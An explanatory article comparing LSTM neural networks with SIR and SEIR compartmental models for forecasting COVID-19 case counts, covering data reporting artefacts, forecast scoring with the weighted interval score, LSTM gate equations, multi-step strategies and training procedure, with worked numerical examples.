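# Forecasting epidemic case counts with LSTM neural networks, and how they compare with compartmental models

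## What is being forecast, and with what two kinds of model?

Epidemic forecasting uses current data to predict how an outbreak will develop over the coming days or weeks. Health agencies use these forecasts to allocate staff and supplies and to time their interventions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, forecasters commonly predicted incidence, the number of new cases reported in a day or a week, as well as deaths and hospital admissions. Two kinds of model produce these forecasts. A compartmental model divides a population into states, such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and computes the flows between them. A data-driven model learns from past counts what tends to come next, without representing how the disease spreads. One popular data-driven model is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence step by step and uses gates to control what it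 keeps from earlier steps.

"Forecast" has a fairly narrow meaning in this field. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, use it for statements about what will happen, given the data so far. A calculation of what would happen if schools closed, or if nobody did anything, is a projection. Compartmental models are used for both, so a projection that assumed no lockdown can be mistaken for a forecast that failed when a lockdown came.

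### Why reported cases differ from infections

Case counts include only infections that were tested, came back positive and were reported, and early in the pandemic most infections were missed. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* estimated that the US had about 6.5 million infections by 18 April 2020, nine times the 721,245 confirmed cases, with a plausible range of 3 to 20 times. Incomplete testing accounted for 84% of the gap and inaccurate tests for the rest. The ratio of infections to reported cases also changes over time. *Global SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence from January 2020 to April 2022*, a pooled analysis of antibody surveys, gives a worldwide median of 51.3 infections per reported case in the third quarter of 2020 and 10.5 a year later, by which time the ratio in high-income countries in the Americas had fallen to 1.8. A constant ratio does fairly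 little harm to a short-term forecast of reported cases, since the curve keeps its shape. A changing ratio does more harm because reported cases can rise when a city doubles its testing, even if transmission stays the same.

Delays also make the most recent counts too low when they first appear. An infected person has to develop symptoms, seek care, take a test and wait for the result, and *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers* adds specimen transport as another source of delay. According to *A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts*, a naive estimate of growth from such counts probably understates how serious the outbreak is.

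Daily counts also vary with the day of the week. *Oscillations in U.S. COVID-19 Incidence and Mortality Data* used spectral analysis to find a 7.0-day cycle in both cases and deaths. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, tests were 2.0 to 2.3 times as likely to be reported on a weekday as on a Sunday, according to *Critical Periods, Critical Time Points and Day-of-the-Week Effects in COVID-19 Surveillance Data*. No single correction fits everywhere, because the pattern differs between states and over time. Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, compared 13 US states and found the lowest counts on Sundays and Mondays overall, an ordinary weekend dip in Colorado and North Dakota, and an irregular pattern during the Omicron wave. Most modellers work around this with seven-day averages or weekly totals. By March 2022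 the great majority of US states had stopped reporting daily. This may have done little harm to forecasts. When Nash and colleagues rebuilt daily counts from weekly totals, forecasts from the rebuilt series scored about as well as those from the real one.

Published counts keep changing as late reports arrive, a process epidemiologists call backfill, and as health departments correct errors. Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, distinguish the reference date, to which a count belongs, from the report date, on which it became available. In Massachusetts, more than 90% of the confirmed cases for a given date had been reported within seven days. But the figures available after one day were off from the settled count by a factor of about 13, averaged on a log scale. A correction model trained on past revisions cut that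 error to around 13%. Backfill is regular enough to model, but other revisions are not. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, found a spike in the published case rate around Charlotte, North Carolina, that stood until 19 October 2020, when a correction lowered it and changed the earlier values as well.

### The SIR and SEIR equations

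The standard compartmental model goes back to Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*. Their general theory let infectivity and recovery vary over the course of each person's illness. The model that epidemiologists now call SIR is the special case in which both rates are constant. With $S$ people susceptible, $I$ infected, $R$ recovered and $N$ in total, it consists of three equations:

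$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\frac{\beta S I}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everybody else were susceptible. Only a fraction $S/N$ is still susceptible, so the first equation multiplies $\beta$ by $S/N$. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is the share of infected people who stop being infectious each day, so $1/\gamma$ is the average length of the infectious period.

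Suppose a city of a million people has 1,000 infected and nobody yet recovered, with $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. In one day there are 0.3 × 1,000 × 0.999, or about 300, new infections and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 recoveries. The number of infected people therefore rises by about 200 to 1,200, which is growth of 20%. The next day starts from 1,200 and gives about 360 new infections and 120 recoveries, and later days are calculated the same way. Incidence is the flow of 300 new infections, not the stock of 1,000 infected people, so it is a mistake to fit $I$ to daily case reports.

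The ratio $\beta/\gamma$ is the basic reproduction number, $R_0$: the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population. Here it is 3. As immunity builds up or behaviour changes, the number that matters is the reproduction number at time $t$, or $R_t$. For SIR and SEIR models Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, give it as

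$$R_t = \beta(t) \times \frac{S(t)}{N} \times D$$

where $D$ is the mean duration of infectiousness, ten days in the example. Infections grow when $R_t$ is above 1 and shrink when it is below. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.3, $R_t$ reaches 1 when a third of the city is still susceptible, and the epidemic turns. Kermack and McKendrick had this result in terms of population density. They also showed that an epidemic dies out before it has reached everyone. For $R_0 = 3$ their final-size equation leaves about 6% of the population untouched.

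They tried the constant-rate model on weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906. Their curve roughly follows the recorded figures and peaks at 890 deaths a week, about 17 weeks in. The calculation assumes that plague in people reflects plague in rats and that every rat has the same chance of infection, and they warned against inferring the values of the constants from the fit. They were also fitting an epidemic that had ended two decades earlier, which is much easier than forecasting one.

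SEIR adds a compartment $E$ for people who have caught the infection but cannot yet pass it on. New infections flow into $E$ instead of $I$, and people leave $E$ for $I$ at a rate $\varepsilon$:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{\beta S I}{N} - \varepsilon E, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \varepsilon E - \gamma I$$

In *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, Rama, Li and colleagues (2026) use a mean latency of 3.7 days for COVID-19, which makes $\varepsilon$ about 0.27. This latency slows the epidemic without changing $R_0$. In the million-person city, with the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$, growth settles at about 11% a day instead of 20%. SIR and SEIR models fitted to the same observed growth therefore give different reproduction numbers. When Gostic and colleagues applied a method derived from SIR to an outbreak simulated with an SEIR model, it underestimated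 $R_t$ whenever the true value was well above 1.

### From equations to a forecast

In practice, a forecaster has to estimate the parameters, usually by choosing the values that best reproduce recent counts, and then run the equations forward past the last data point. Rama and colleagues do this in a rolling window. Each week they fit $R_0$ to all the data so far, giving the latest week full weight, the week before half, the one before that a third, and so on, and then run the model one to four weeks ahead. Many parameter values fit nearly equally well, especially early on, when the growth rate can be estimated from the counts but $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can hardly be separated. The output is therefore a set of curves, whose spread gives the range of the forecast.

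The model must also link infections to the figures that authorities report. For London's first COVID-19 wave, Rama and colleagues fitted weekly deaths, so they added a deaths compartment, fatality rates for 16 age groups, and a notification delay of 7 to 35 days.

Their compartmental model did worse than a simple baseline on the London data. It was deliberately simple, with no information about interventions or mobility, and each fit used a single $R_0$ for the whole period, even though London went into lockdown during that time. Practical versions let $\beta$ vary over time mainly to capture such changes. In the plain SIR model, an epidemic slows only when susceptible people run short, which was not close to happening in the spring of 2020. The estimate of 6.5 million US infections by mid-April amounts to 19 per 1,000 people, enough immunity to lower $R_t$ by only about 2%. Any larger change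 in transmission had to come through $\beta$, which reflects how often people meet and how easily the virus passes between them, and so depends on factors such as distancing, masks, school holidays and new variants.

The forecast is very sensitive to $\beta$. In the million-person SIR example, growth of 20% a day multiplies infections roughly thirteenfold in two weeks. If people halve their contacts, so that $\beta$ drops to 0.15, growth falls to 5% a day and infections only double in that time.

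A compartmental model can let $\beta$ vary in several ways. UMass-MechBayes gives $\beta$ a new value in each measurement period and imposes no fixed formula on its course. Lucas, Vahedi and Karimzadeh (2021), in *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence*, single out this model as one of the more accurate for US counties. This approach captures past changes in $\beta$, but a forecast also needs an assumption about its future values, and a common one is that $\beta$ stays at its latest value. Of 26 models that Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, only three assumed that distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Nash and colleagues, whose model tracks $R_t$ directly without compartments, estimate it from the last ten days and hold it constant for the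 next 28. Their errors grew with each week ahead, as one would expect, since transmission is less likely to stay constant over a longer period.

### Learning from past counts instead

The other approach uses examples to find a function that takes past counts as input and returns future counts, without modelling how the disease spreads. McDonald and colleagues use about the simplest such function, a weighted sum of the current case rate, the rate one week ago and the rate two weeks ago, plus a constant. They fit the weights to the latest 21 days of data from 306 US hospital regions, which makes 6,426 examples. No term in the sum represents susceptible people, recovery or contact. An LSTM replaces the weighted sum with a far more flexible function and can also take in other series, such as mobility or weather. With this approach, nobody has to decide in advance how transmission works or what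 $\beta$ will do, but the method needs many examples and the fitted function is hard to interpret. Lucas and colleagues suggest that scarcity of data is one reason epidemiologists rarely worked this way before 2020. The SARS outbreak of 2003, for example, infected around 8,000 people worldwide, eight of them in the United States.

### How forecasters keep score

Comparing such different models requires a common target and a common standard for judging forecasts. For COVID-19 in the United States, both came largely from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up in 2020 to collect forecasts from many teams in one format. Its case forecasts were made for one to four weeks ahead, and this lead time is called the horizon. A two-week-ahead forecast predicts the count for the second week, Sunday to Saturday, not the total for both weeks.

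The Hub also supplied two reference forecasts. The first, a persistence baseline, predicts that case counts will stay at this week's level for all four horizons, with ranges based on the recent errors of the same rule. A model that cannot beat this baseline adds nothing useful. The second, an ensemble, combines the models by taking the median of all eligible submissions, which numbered fewer than ten in April 2020 and up to 49 that December. Lucas and colleagues note that the ensemble was rarely the most accurate on any single prediction but was better on average than its members.

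The two most common measures of error for single-number forecasts are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). The MAE is the average distance between forecast and outcome, in cases. The MAPE divides each distance by the outcome before averaging. A forecast of 1,100 cases against an outcome of 1,000 is off by 100 cases, or 10%. Both measures have well-known faults. Large places and large waves contribute most to the MAE, so a model can score well by being accurate in a large place such as Los Angeles. The MAPE can be very high when counts are small, since a forecast of four cases against an outcome of one is a 300% error. It also limits the error of a forecast that is too low to 100%, while the error of one that is too high has no limit.

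Neither measure takes account of how sure the forecaster was. Most epidemic forecasts now come as ranges, for example an interval that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. The obvious check is coverage, the share of outcomes that did land inside. Coverage alone is easy to game, since an absurdly wide range always contains the outcome. The interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommend for epidemics, charges for width as well. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, it is

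$$IS_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(l - y)\,\mathbf{1}(y < l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(y - u)\,\mathbf{1}(y > u)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so at most one of the two penalties applies. Lower scores are better. Suppose the 80% range is 800 to 1,200 and the true value is 1,300. The width is 400, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the multiplier $2/\alpha$ is 10, and the true value lies 100 above the upper end. The score is 400 + 10 × 100 = 1,400. A narrower range of 900 to 1,100 would have scored 200 + 10 × 200 = 2,200, and a wider one of 600 to 1,400 would have scored 800. If the true value had been 1,000, the narrower range would have scored best, with 200, compared with 400 for the original range and 800 for the wider one.

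The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ such ranges with the median forecast $m$:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}} \left( \frac{1}{2}\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, IS_{\alpha_k} \right)$$

With a median of 1,000 and the single range from the example, this comes to (150 + 140) / 1.5, or about 193. The result is in cases, and for a forecast with no ranges it reduces to the absolute error, here 300, so a single number and a full set of intervals can be compared on the same scale. The Hub's standard format has 11 intervals, and its county case forecasts have three. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the WIS the "de facto standard" for probabilistic forecasts in epidemiology. Lopez and colleagues report the WIS relative to the persistence baseline, so a value below 1 means the model did better than assuming no change.

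Forecasters get their best expected WIS by reporting what they really believe, but a different score can reverse a ranking. Bracher and colleagues give the example of two forecasts, one centred on 60 cases with a broad spread and one centred on 80 with a narrower spread, when the outcome is 190. The second gets the better (lower) WIS, 87.8 against 103.9, because it came closer. The first does better on the older logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The WIS seems more sensible for someone planning hospital beds. Like the MAE, though, it gives more weight to large counts, so Nash and colleagues score their forecasts on a logarithmic scale, with a close relative of the WIS.

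### Retrospective and real-time forecasts

A team submits a real-time forecast before the outcome occurs. Researchers compute a retrospective forecast afterwards, by cutting off a historical series at some date and predicting the part hidden from the model. In their guidelines, Pollett and colleagues recommend that every study state which of the two it contains.

One difference is that a series downloaded a year later has its backfill complete and its spikes corrected, while a forecaster at the time had the raw version. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, for instance, deliberately used finalized data to see what models could do in an idealized setting, and adds that a forecaster on the day would also have had one to three fewer days of data. McDonald and colleagues found that training and forecasting on finalized data made average scores look up to 10%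 better than they would have been with the data available at the time. It also changed the ranking of models. Two medical-claims series seemed equally useful in finalized form, but not in the versions available at the time, because one was revised more heavily.

Researchers can fix this if someone has kept the old versions of the data. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a database that stores each figure with its event date and issue date, so that a study can train its model on exactly the data available on, say, 28 September 2020. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* had already recommended the same practice. However, using old data versions does not remove hindsight. Someone who tests a model in 2022 on the winter of 2020 knows that a large wave came, and can keep adjusting the input window, the covariates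 or the size of the network until the model predicts the hidden part of the curve well. Submitting a forecast in advance prevents this.

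## How does an LSTM turn past counts into a forecast?

The LSTM is a refinement of a simpler design, the recurrent neural network, which reads a case series one day at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The summary is a list of numbers known as the hidden state. Each day the network computes a new hidden state $h_t$ from that day's count $x_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$:

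$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $U$ and the constant $b$, which are the same for every day. The function $\tanh$ maps the result to a value between −1 and 1. After the last day of the input window (the consecutive past days used for one forecast), an output layer converts the final hidden state into a prediction.

The hidden state depends on the order of the counts. For example, a network might have a single unit with $W = 0.5$, $U = 0.8$ and $b = 0$, and take counts rescaled to small numbers. Two days of rising cases, 0.2 and then 0.4, produce a hidden state of 0.27, while the same counts in falling order produce 0.25. A real network has dozens of units, so the output layer receives dozens of such values instead of one.

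### Why the training signal fades

Training works backwards through the days from the error in a forecast to find how much each weight contributed to that error. In a network with one unit, each step back multiplies the error signal by the recurrent weight $U$ and by the slope of the squeezing function on that day. If the product of these two numbers is 0.5 every day, the signal shrinks to 0.00006 of its original size over 14 days, so the network learns from yesterday's count but hardly at all from the count two weeks ago. If the product is 1.5, the signal grows almost 300-fold and training becomes unstable.

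*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), which introduced the LSTM, explains why larger weights and a higher learning rate don't fix the vanishing training signal in earlier recurrent networks. Each step back in time multiplies the signal by a weight times the slope of the unit's activation function. The S-shaped logistic function, a common choice at the time, has a slope of at most 0.25, so this factor stays below 1 unless the weight exceeds 4. Larger weights push the unit onto the flat ends of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight rises. A higher learning rate strengthens recent and distant signals alike, so the imbalance remains. The slope of $\tanh$ can reach 1, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

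Hochreiter's *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions* describes a task in which a network must remember the first symbol of a sequence to predict the last. An older training method succeeded in at most 78% of trials with a delay of four steps, and it never succeeded with a delay of ten. The LSTM succeeded in every trial with a delay of 100 steps, and it handled a delay of 1,000 on a harder task.

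Case forecasting rarely needs the LSTM's long memory because the input windows are short. COVID-LSTM, the US county model of Lucas and colleagues, takes ten weekly values as input. Chandra, Jain and Chauhan (2021), in *Deep learning via LSTM models for COVID-19 infection forecasting in India*, use six values from a daily series. An LSTM may still train more reliably than competing methods. On a grammar-learning test without long delays, Hochreiter reports success in 97 to 100% of LSTM trials, against 50% for the best competitor with a stated success rate.

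### The cell state and its gates

The remedy was a unit that has no squeezing function and feeds back into itself with a fixed weight of 1. It therefore holds its value from one step to the next, and the error signal passing back through it is multiplied by exactly 1 at each step, so it does not shrink. Such a unit is hard to train on its own because the same incoming weight has to let useful inputs in and keep irrelevant ones out, and the outgoing weight has a similar conflict. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added an input gate and an output gate, which are multipliers that the network recomputes at each step.

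The original LSTM had no forget gate. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that on a continuous stream of data the stored value could grow indefinitely until the network broke down. Their forget gate allows the unit to reset itself, and it is now standard. With it, the LSTM consists of six equations, here in the notation of Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*:

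$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{C}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$C_t = f_t \odot C_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{C}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(C_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which returns a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The first three lines define the forget, input and output gates, each of which applies its own weights to today's count and yesterday's hidden state.

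The cell state $C_t$ is the memory. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of yesterday's memory remains: a value near 1 could carry the recent level of cases forward, and a value near 0 could clear it when a new wave makes the old level irrelevant. The candidate $\tilde{C}_t$ is the new information from today's count, and can be negative, so it can lower the memory as well as raise it. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters, and might stay low for an implausible Sunday figure. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in the hidden state $h_t$, which feeds the output layer and the next day's gates. These are only possible uses. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the forecast error, and the result may be a unit whose role is hard to describe.

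For example, suppose that at one time step a single unit has an old cell state of 1.0, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5, a candidate of 0.4 and an output gate of 0.8. The new cell state is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.1, and the hidden state is 0.8 × tanh(1.1), or about 0.64. If the forget gate were 0.1 instead, the new cell state would be 0.3 and the hidden state about 0.23.

The forget gate brings back some of the fading that the original design avoided. Each step back along the cell state multiplies the error signal by $f_t$, so a gate that stays at 0.9 leaves 0.23 of the signal after 14 days. That is still far more than 0.00006, and the network can learn to hold the gate closer to 1. It is worth checking the equations in an epidemic paper before programming an LSTM from them. Chandra and colleagues print an extra $\sigma$ around the whole cell-state update, which would confine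 the memory to values between 0 and 1 and turn the 1.1 in the example into 0.75.

An LSTM layer has many such units, and each unit's gates use the hidden states of all the others, so the number of weights rises quickly as units are added. Each network in COVID-LSTM takes ten input series and has two LSTM layers of 64 units, followed by an ordinary layer of 32 units and a single output. By the equations above, each network has about 54,000 adjustable parameters, while the plain SIR model has two, $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

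Many epidemic papers use one of two variants. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), introduced in 2014, has two gates instead of three and no separate cell state, so it needs fewer weights. A bidirectional LSTM adds a second LSTM that reads the window from the newest day to the oldest, then combines the hidden states of the two. The window contains only past counts, so reading it backward doesn't give the model access to future ones.

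### Forecasting several days ahead

The simplest output layer adds a constant to a weighted sum of the final hidden states, and the forecaster converts the result from the network's scale back into cases. Every hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so with fixed weights the sum has a maximum, which is a drawback when a wave outgrows all earlier ones. This layer also produces only one number, such as tomorrow's count, but forecasters have several ways to predict further ahead.

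The oldest is the recursive strategy. A model $f$ trained to predict one day ahead makes a forecast, which then takes its place in the window as if it were a real count:

$$\hat{y}_{T+1} = f(y_T, y_{T-1}, \ldots, y_{T-d+1}), \qquad \hat{y}_{T+2} = f(\hat{y}_{T+1}, y_T, \ldots, y_{T-d+2})$$

Here $d$ is the length of the window, and hats mark forecasts. Any error in the first forecast becomes an error in the input to the second. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, point out that accuracy is most at risk once the horizon is longer than the window, because the model then works entirely from its own forecasts. Chandra and colleagues forecast 60 days this way from a window of six values, so within about two weeks the input contained only forecasts.

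Moreira gives a formula for the simplest recursive model, which multiplies the last value by a constant $\phi$ at every step. If the estimate of $\phi$ is off by $\delta$, the error after $h$ steps is

$$e_{T+h} = \phi^h y_T - (\phi + \delta)^h y_T$$

Suppose cases grow by 5% a day from 1,000, but the model has learned a rate of 6%. Tomorrow's forecast is 1,060 instead of 1,050, an error of about 1%. After two weeks the forecast is 2,261 against a true 1,980, which is 14% too high, and after four weeks it is 30% too high. An LSTM's errors compound too, but they can grow faster or slower than this because it does not apply a constant growth factor. If the network takes covariates such as mobility, the forecaster has to supply future values for those too.

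A forecast with more steps can still be more accurate, because daily data also give the network more examples to learn from. Moreira used an LSTM to forecast a year of Portuguese public spending on IT contracts. The error in the yearly total was 19.7% with monthly data, 35.9% with two-weekly data and 4.4% with daily data. Each figure comes from a single random starting point for the network, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

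The direct strategy trains a separate model for each day of the horizon, so a fourteen-day forecast requires fourteen models. Each model takes only real counts as input, so errors cannot accumulate from one day to the next. But the models are trained independently, and Ben Taieb and colleagues warn that they can produce a broken curve where the best forecast is a smooth trend.

A third option is one network with an output for every day, which predicts the whole horizon at once:

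$$[\hat{y}_{T+1}, \ldots, \hat{y}_{T+H}] = F(y_T, \ldots, y_{T-d+1})$$

This avoids feedback and lets the network apply what it has learned to every forecast day. All nine deep-learning designs in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) forecast this way. It is somewhat less flexible, though, because one model structure has to predict both tomorrow and the end of the horizon.

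The best strategy seems to depend on the data. Ben Taieb and colleagues compared the strategies on 111 series from a forecasting competition, using a form of local regression rather than a neural network, and those that predict several steps at once did best. *Stratify* (Green, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 datasets with five types of model and found that no strategy was consistently best. It describes the trade-off as one of bias against variance. A recursive model is biased over long horizons because it learns to minimise the error one step ahead rather than, say, 14 steps ahead. Direct models learn to minimise the error at the horizon they forecast, but their forecasts vary more with the particular data they were trained on, especially when data are scarce. The paper also introduces combinations in which one strategy makes the forecast and another corrects its errors. The best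 of these beat every existing strategy in over 84% of 1,080 experiments.

The encoder–decoder LSTM uses two networks. The encoder condenses the window of past counts into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns that list into one forecast per day. The input and output can therefore differ in length, which made the design popular for machine translation. The design can still have the feedback problem. As *Forecasting* (2020) notes, how the modeller sets up the decoder determines which strategy it follows, and a decoder that takes in its own previous prediction can accumulate errors like any recursive model.

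Chandra and colleagues compared three designs on daily cases in India, each predicting four days at once. They trained on data up to 15 May 2021 and tested on the following four months. The table gives the root mean squared error in cases, averaged over 30 training runs. This measure gives more weight to large errors than the MAE does.

| Design | India | Delhi | Maharashtra |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 35,540 | 266 | 1,925 |
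| Bidirectional LSTM | 37,948 | 242 | 1,748 |
| Encoder–decoder LSTM | 62,595 | 435 | 1,594 |

These results give little reason to prefer the more elaborate designs, because each design ranks first once and the encoder–decoder's lead in Maharashtra is well within the variation between its own training runs (standard deviation 543).

### Ranges instead of single numbers

A network can produce ranges if its output layer predicts quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the value that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. To train an output $q$ for the quantile $\tau$, the modeller replaces the usual squared error with the quantile loss:

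$$L_\tau(y, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q \\ (1 - \tau)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q \end{cases}$$

For $\tau = 0.9$ and a forecast of 1,200, the loss is 0.9 × 100 = 90 if the outcome is 1,300, but only 0.1 × 100 = 10 if the outcome is 1,100. The loss penalizes a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so training raises the forecast until only about one outcome in ten lies above it.

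Lucas and colleagues gave COVID-LSTM seven outputs, one for the median and two for the ends of each of the Forecast Hub's three county ranges (50%, 80% and 95%), and minimised the sum of their losses. That sum is exactly 3.5 times the WIS, so the network is trained directly on the score later used to evaluate it. In their plots for six counties, most of the one-week-ahead 95% ranges contain the reported count, and many of the misses coincide with sudden changes in reporting. In Los Angeles, for example, reported cases fell by about 40% in the week starting 16 January 2021, probably because the week before had included a holiday backlog.

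Alternatively, the network can output the parameters of a probability distribution. For case counts the usual choice is the negative binomial, which gives probabilities only to whole numbers from zero upwards. *DeepAR* (2017), a widely used recurrent forecasting model, has one output for the mean $\mu$ and another for a shape parameter $\alpha$. The probability of a count $z$, in a form equivalent to the one in *A Worrying Analysis of Probabilistic Time-series Models for Sales Forecasting* (2020), is

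$$P(z) = \frac{\Gamma(z + r)}{z!\,\Gamma(r)} \left(\frac{r}{r+\mu}\right)^{r} \left(\frac{\mu}{r+\mu}\right)^{z}$$

where $r = 1/\alpha$ and $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. Training makes the observed counts as probable as possible. The variance is $\mu + \alpha\mu^2$, so $\alpha$ controls how erratic the counts can be. With a mean of 100 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the standard deviation is 33. The simpler Poisson distribution would fix it at 10, much too small for counts that arrive in clusters and reporting batches. To look several days ahead, the forecaster draws a random count from tomorrow's distribution, feeds it back in, draws the next day's count, and repeats the whole run many times. The spread of the simulated curves gives the range, and it widens as uncertainty accumulates. There is little theory to say when such ranges are trustworthy: *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression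 for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (2026) describes the statistical behaviour of deep forecasters on sparse, erratic counts as largely unknown.

A method that takes less computation uses dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. If the forecaster leaves dropout on at prediction time and runs the same window through the network a hundred times, the network produces a hundred slightly different forecasts. Chandra and colleagues got their ranges in a related way, by training each network 30 times from different random starting weights. In both cases the spread reflects uncertainty about the network's weights but not the randomness of the counts themselves, so the ranges tend to be too narrow unless the forecaster adds that noise separately.

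## How is the network trained on a daily case series?

An LSTM learns from examples that pair a stretch of past counts with the counts that followed. To produce these examples, a modeller smooths the reported series, rescales it and cuts it into overlapping pieces. The table shows three weeks of reported cases from an invented town where incidence grows by 20% a week.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Daily average |
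|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 120 | 130 | 125 | 128 | 122 | 70 | 40 | 105 |
| Week 2 | 144 | 156 | 150 | 154 | 146 | 84 | 48 | 126 |
| Week 3 | 173 | 187 | 180 | 184 | 175 | 101 | 57 | 151 |

### Smoothing and scaling the counts

A trailing seven-day average removes the weekend dip by replacing each count with the mean of that day and the six days before, so every value includes one Sunday. In week 2 the raw counts fall from 154 on Thursday to 48 on Sunday, while the average rises from 119 to 126. But the average reflects the level of about three days earlier, so it is about 7% too low when cases grow at this rate.

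The modeller then shrinks the numbers, because large inputs push the gates onto the flat ends of their curves. Min-max scaling sets the lowest value in the training data to 0 and the highest to 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Suppose the town has 365 smoothed values, and those in the training period range from 5 to 400. A value of 126 is scaled to (126 − 5)/(400 − 5), or 0.31. If a later wave reaches 900, that value is scaled to 2.27, far above the training range of 0 to 1.

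Taking logarithms before scaling reduces this problem. The average of 126 then becomes 0.74 and the later peak of 900 becomes 1.19, only a little above the old maximum. Logarithms also turn steady percentage growth into a straight line. A 20% rise adds 0.18 to the natural logarithm whether cases go from 105 to 126 or from 1,050 to 1,260, so a network can apply what it learned in a small wave to a larger one. Zero has no logarithm, so modellers usually add 1 to every count first.

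### Cutting windows and splitting the year

With an input window of 14 days and a horizon of seven, the first example uses days 1 to 14 to predict days 15 to 21. Each later example starts one day after the previous one, so 365 daily values give 345 examples.

The modeller has to set aside part of the year for testing and should split the days in calendar order. Days 1 to 255 could serve for training, days 256 to 310 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop), and days 311 to 365 for a final test. Dividing the days before cutting the windows is safest, because 20 of the 345 windows straddle each boundary. That leaves 235 windows for training. A test window may take its inputs from before the boundary, because a forecaster would have known those counts, but all the days it predicts must come after the boundary.

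A single test period covers only one phase of an epidemic. *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Du, Dong and colleagues, 2023) scored a US state-level LSTM over 52 consecutive weeks. Its accuracy was fairly stable from August to November 2020, so a test on those months alone would have missed the much larger variation in January and May 2021, when falling case numbers levelled off.

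A rolling evaluation repeats the whole procedure as time advances. *SpatialEpiBench* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) applies one to 11 epidemic datasets. Each model trains from scratch on the latest 100 observations, with the last fifth used for validation. It then forecasts from each of the next eight dates before the training period moves forward by eight steps.

### Fitting the network and converting its output

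Training starts from random weights. The network makes forecasts for a batch of, say, 32 windows, and a loss function measures how far the forecasts are from the true values. The loss is often mean squared error, computed on the scaled numbers. An optimiser, usually Adam, then changes the weights to reduce the loss. Adam adjusts the size of each weight's step according to that weight's recent error signals. The town's 235 training windows make eight batches, and one pass through all of them is an epoch.

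The training loss generally keeps falling over the epochs, but at some point the network starts to overfit, learning accidents of the training data such as a reporting backlog in one particular week. Early stopping limits overfitting by checking the loss on the validation windows after each epoch. Suppose the validation loss falls to 0.006 at epoch 34 and then drifts up to 0.011, while the training loss continues to fall. The modeller stops training once ten epochs have passed without improvement and restores the weights from epoch 34.

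The number of training epochs varies widely. Rashed and Hirata (2021), in *One-Year Lesson*, train their model of Japanese prefectures for 2,000 epochs, while Lucas and colleagues train COVID-LSTM for 15 and keep the model from the epoch with the lowest training error. Overfitting can't be detected from training error alone, although a run of 15 epochs leaves less time for it to develop.

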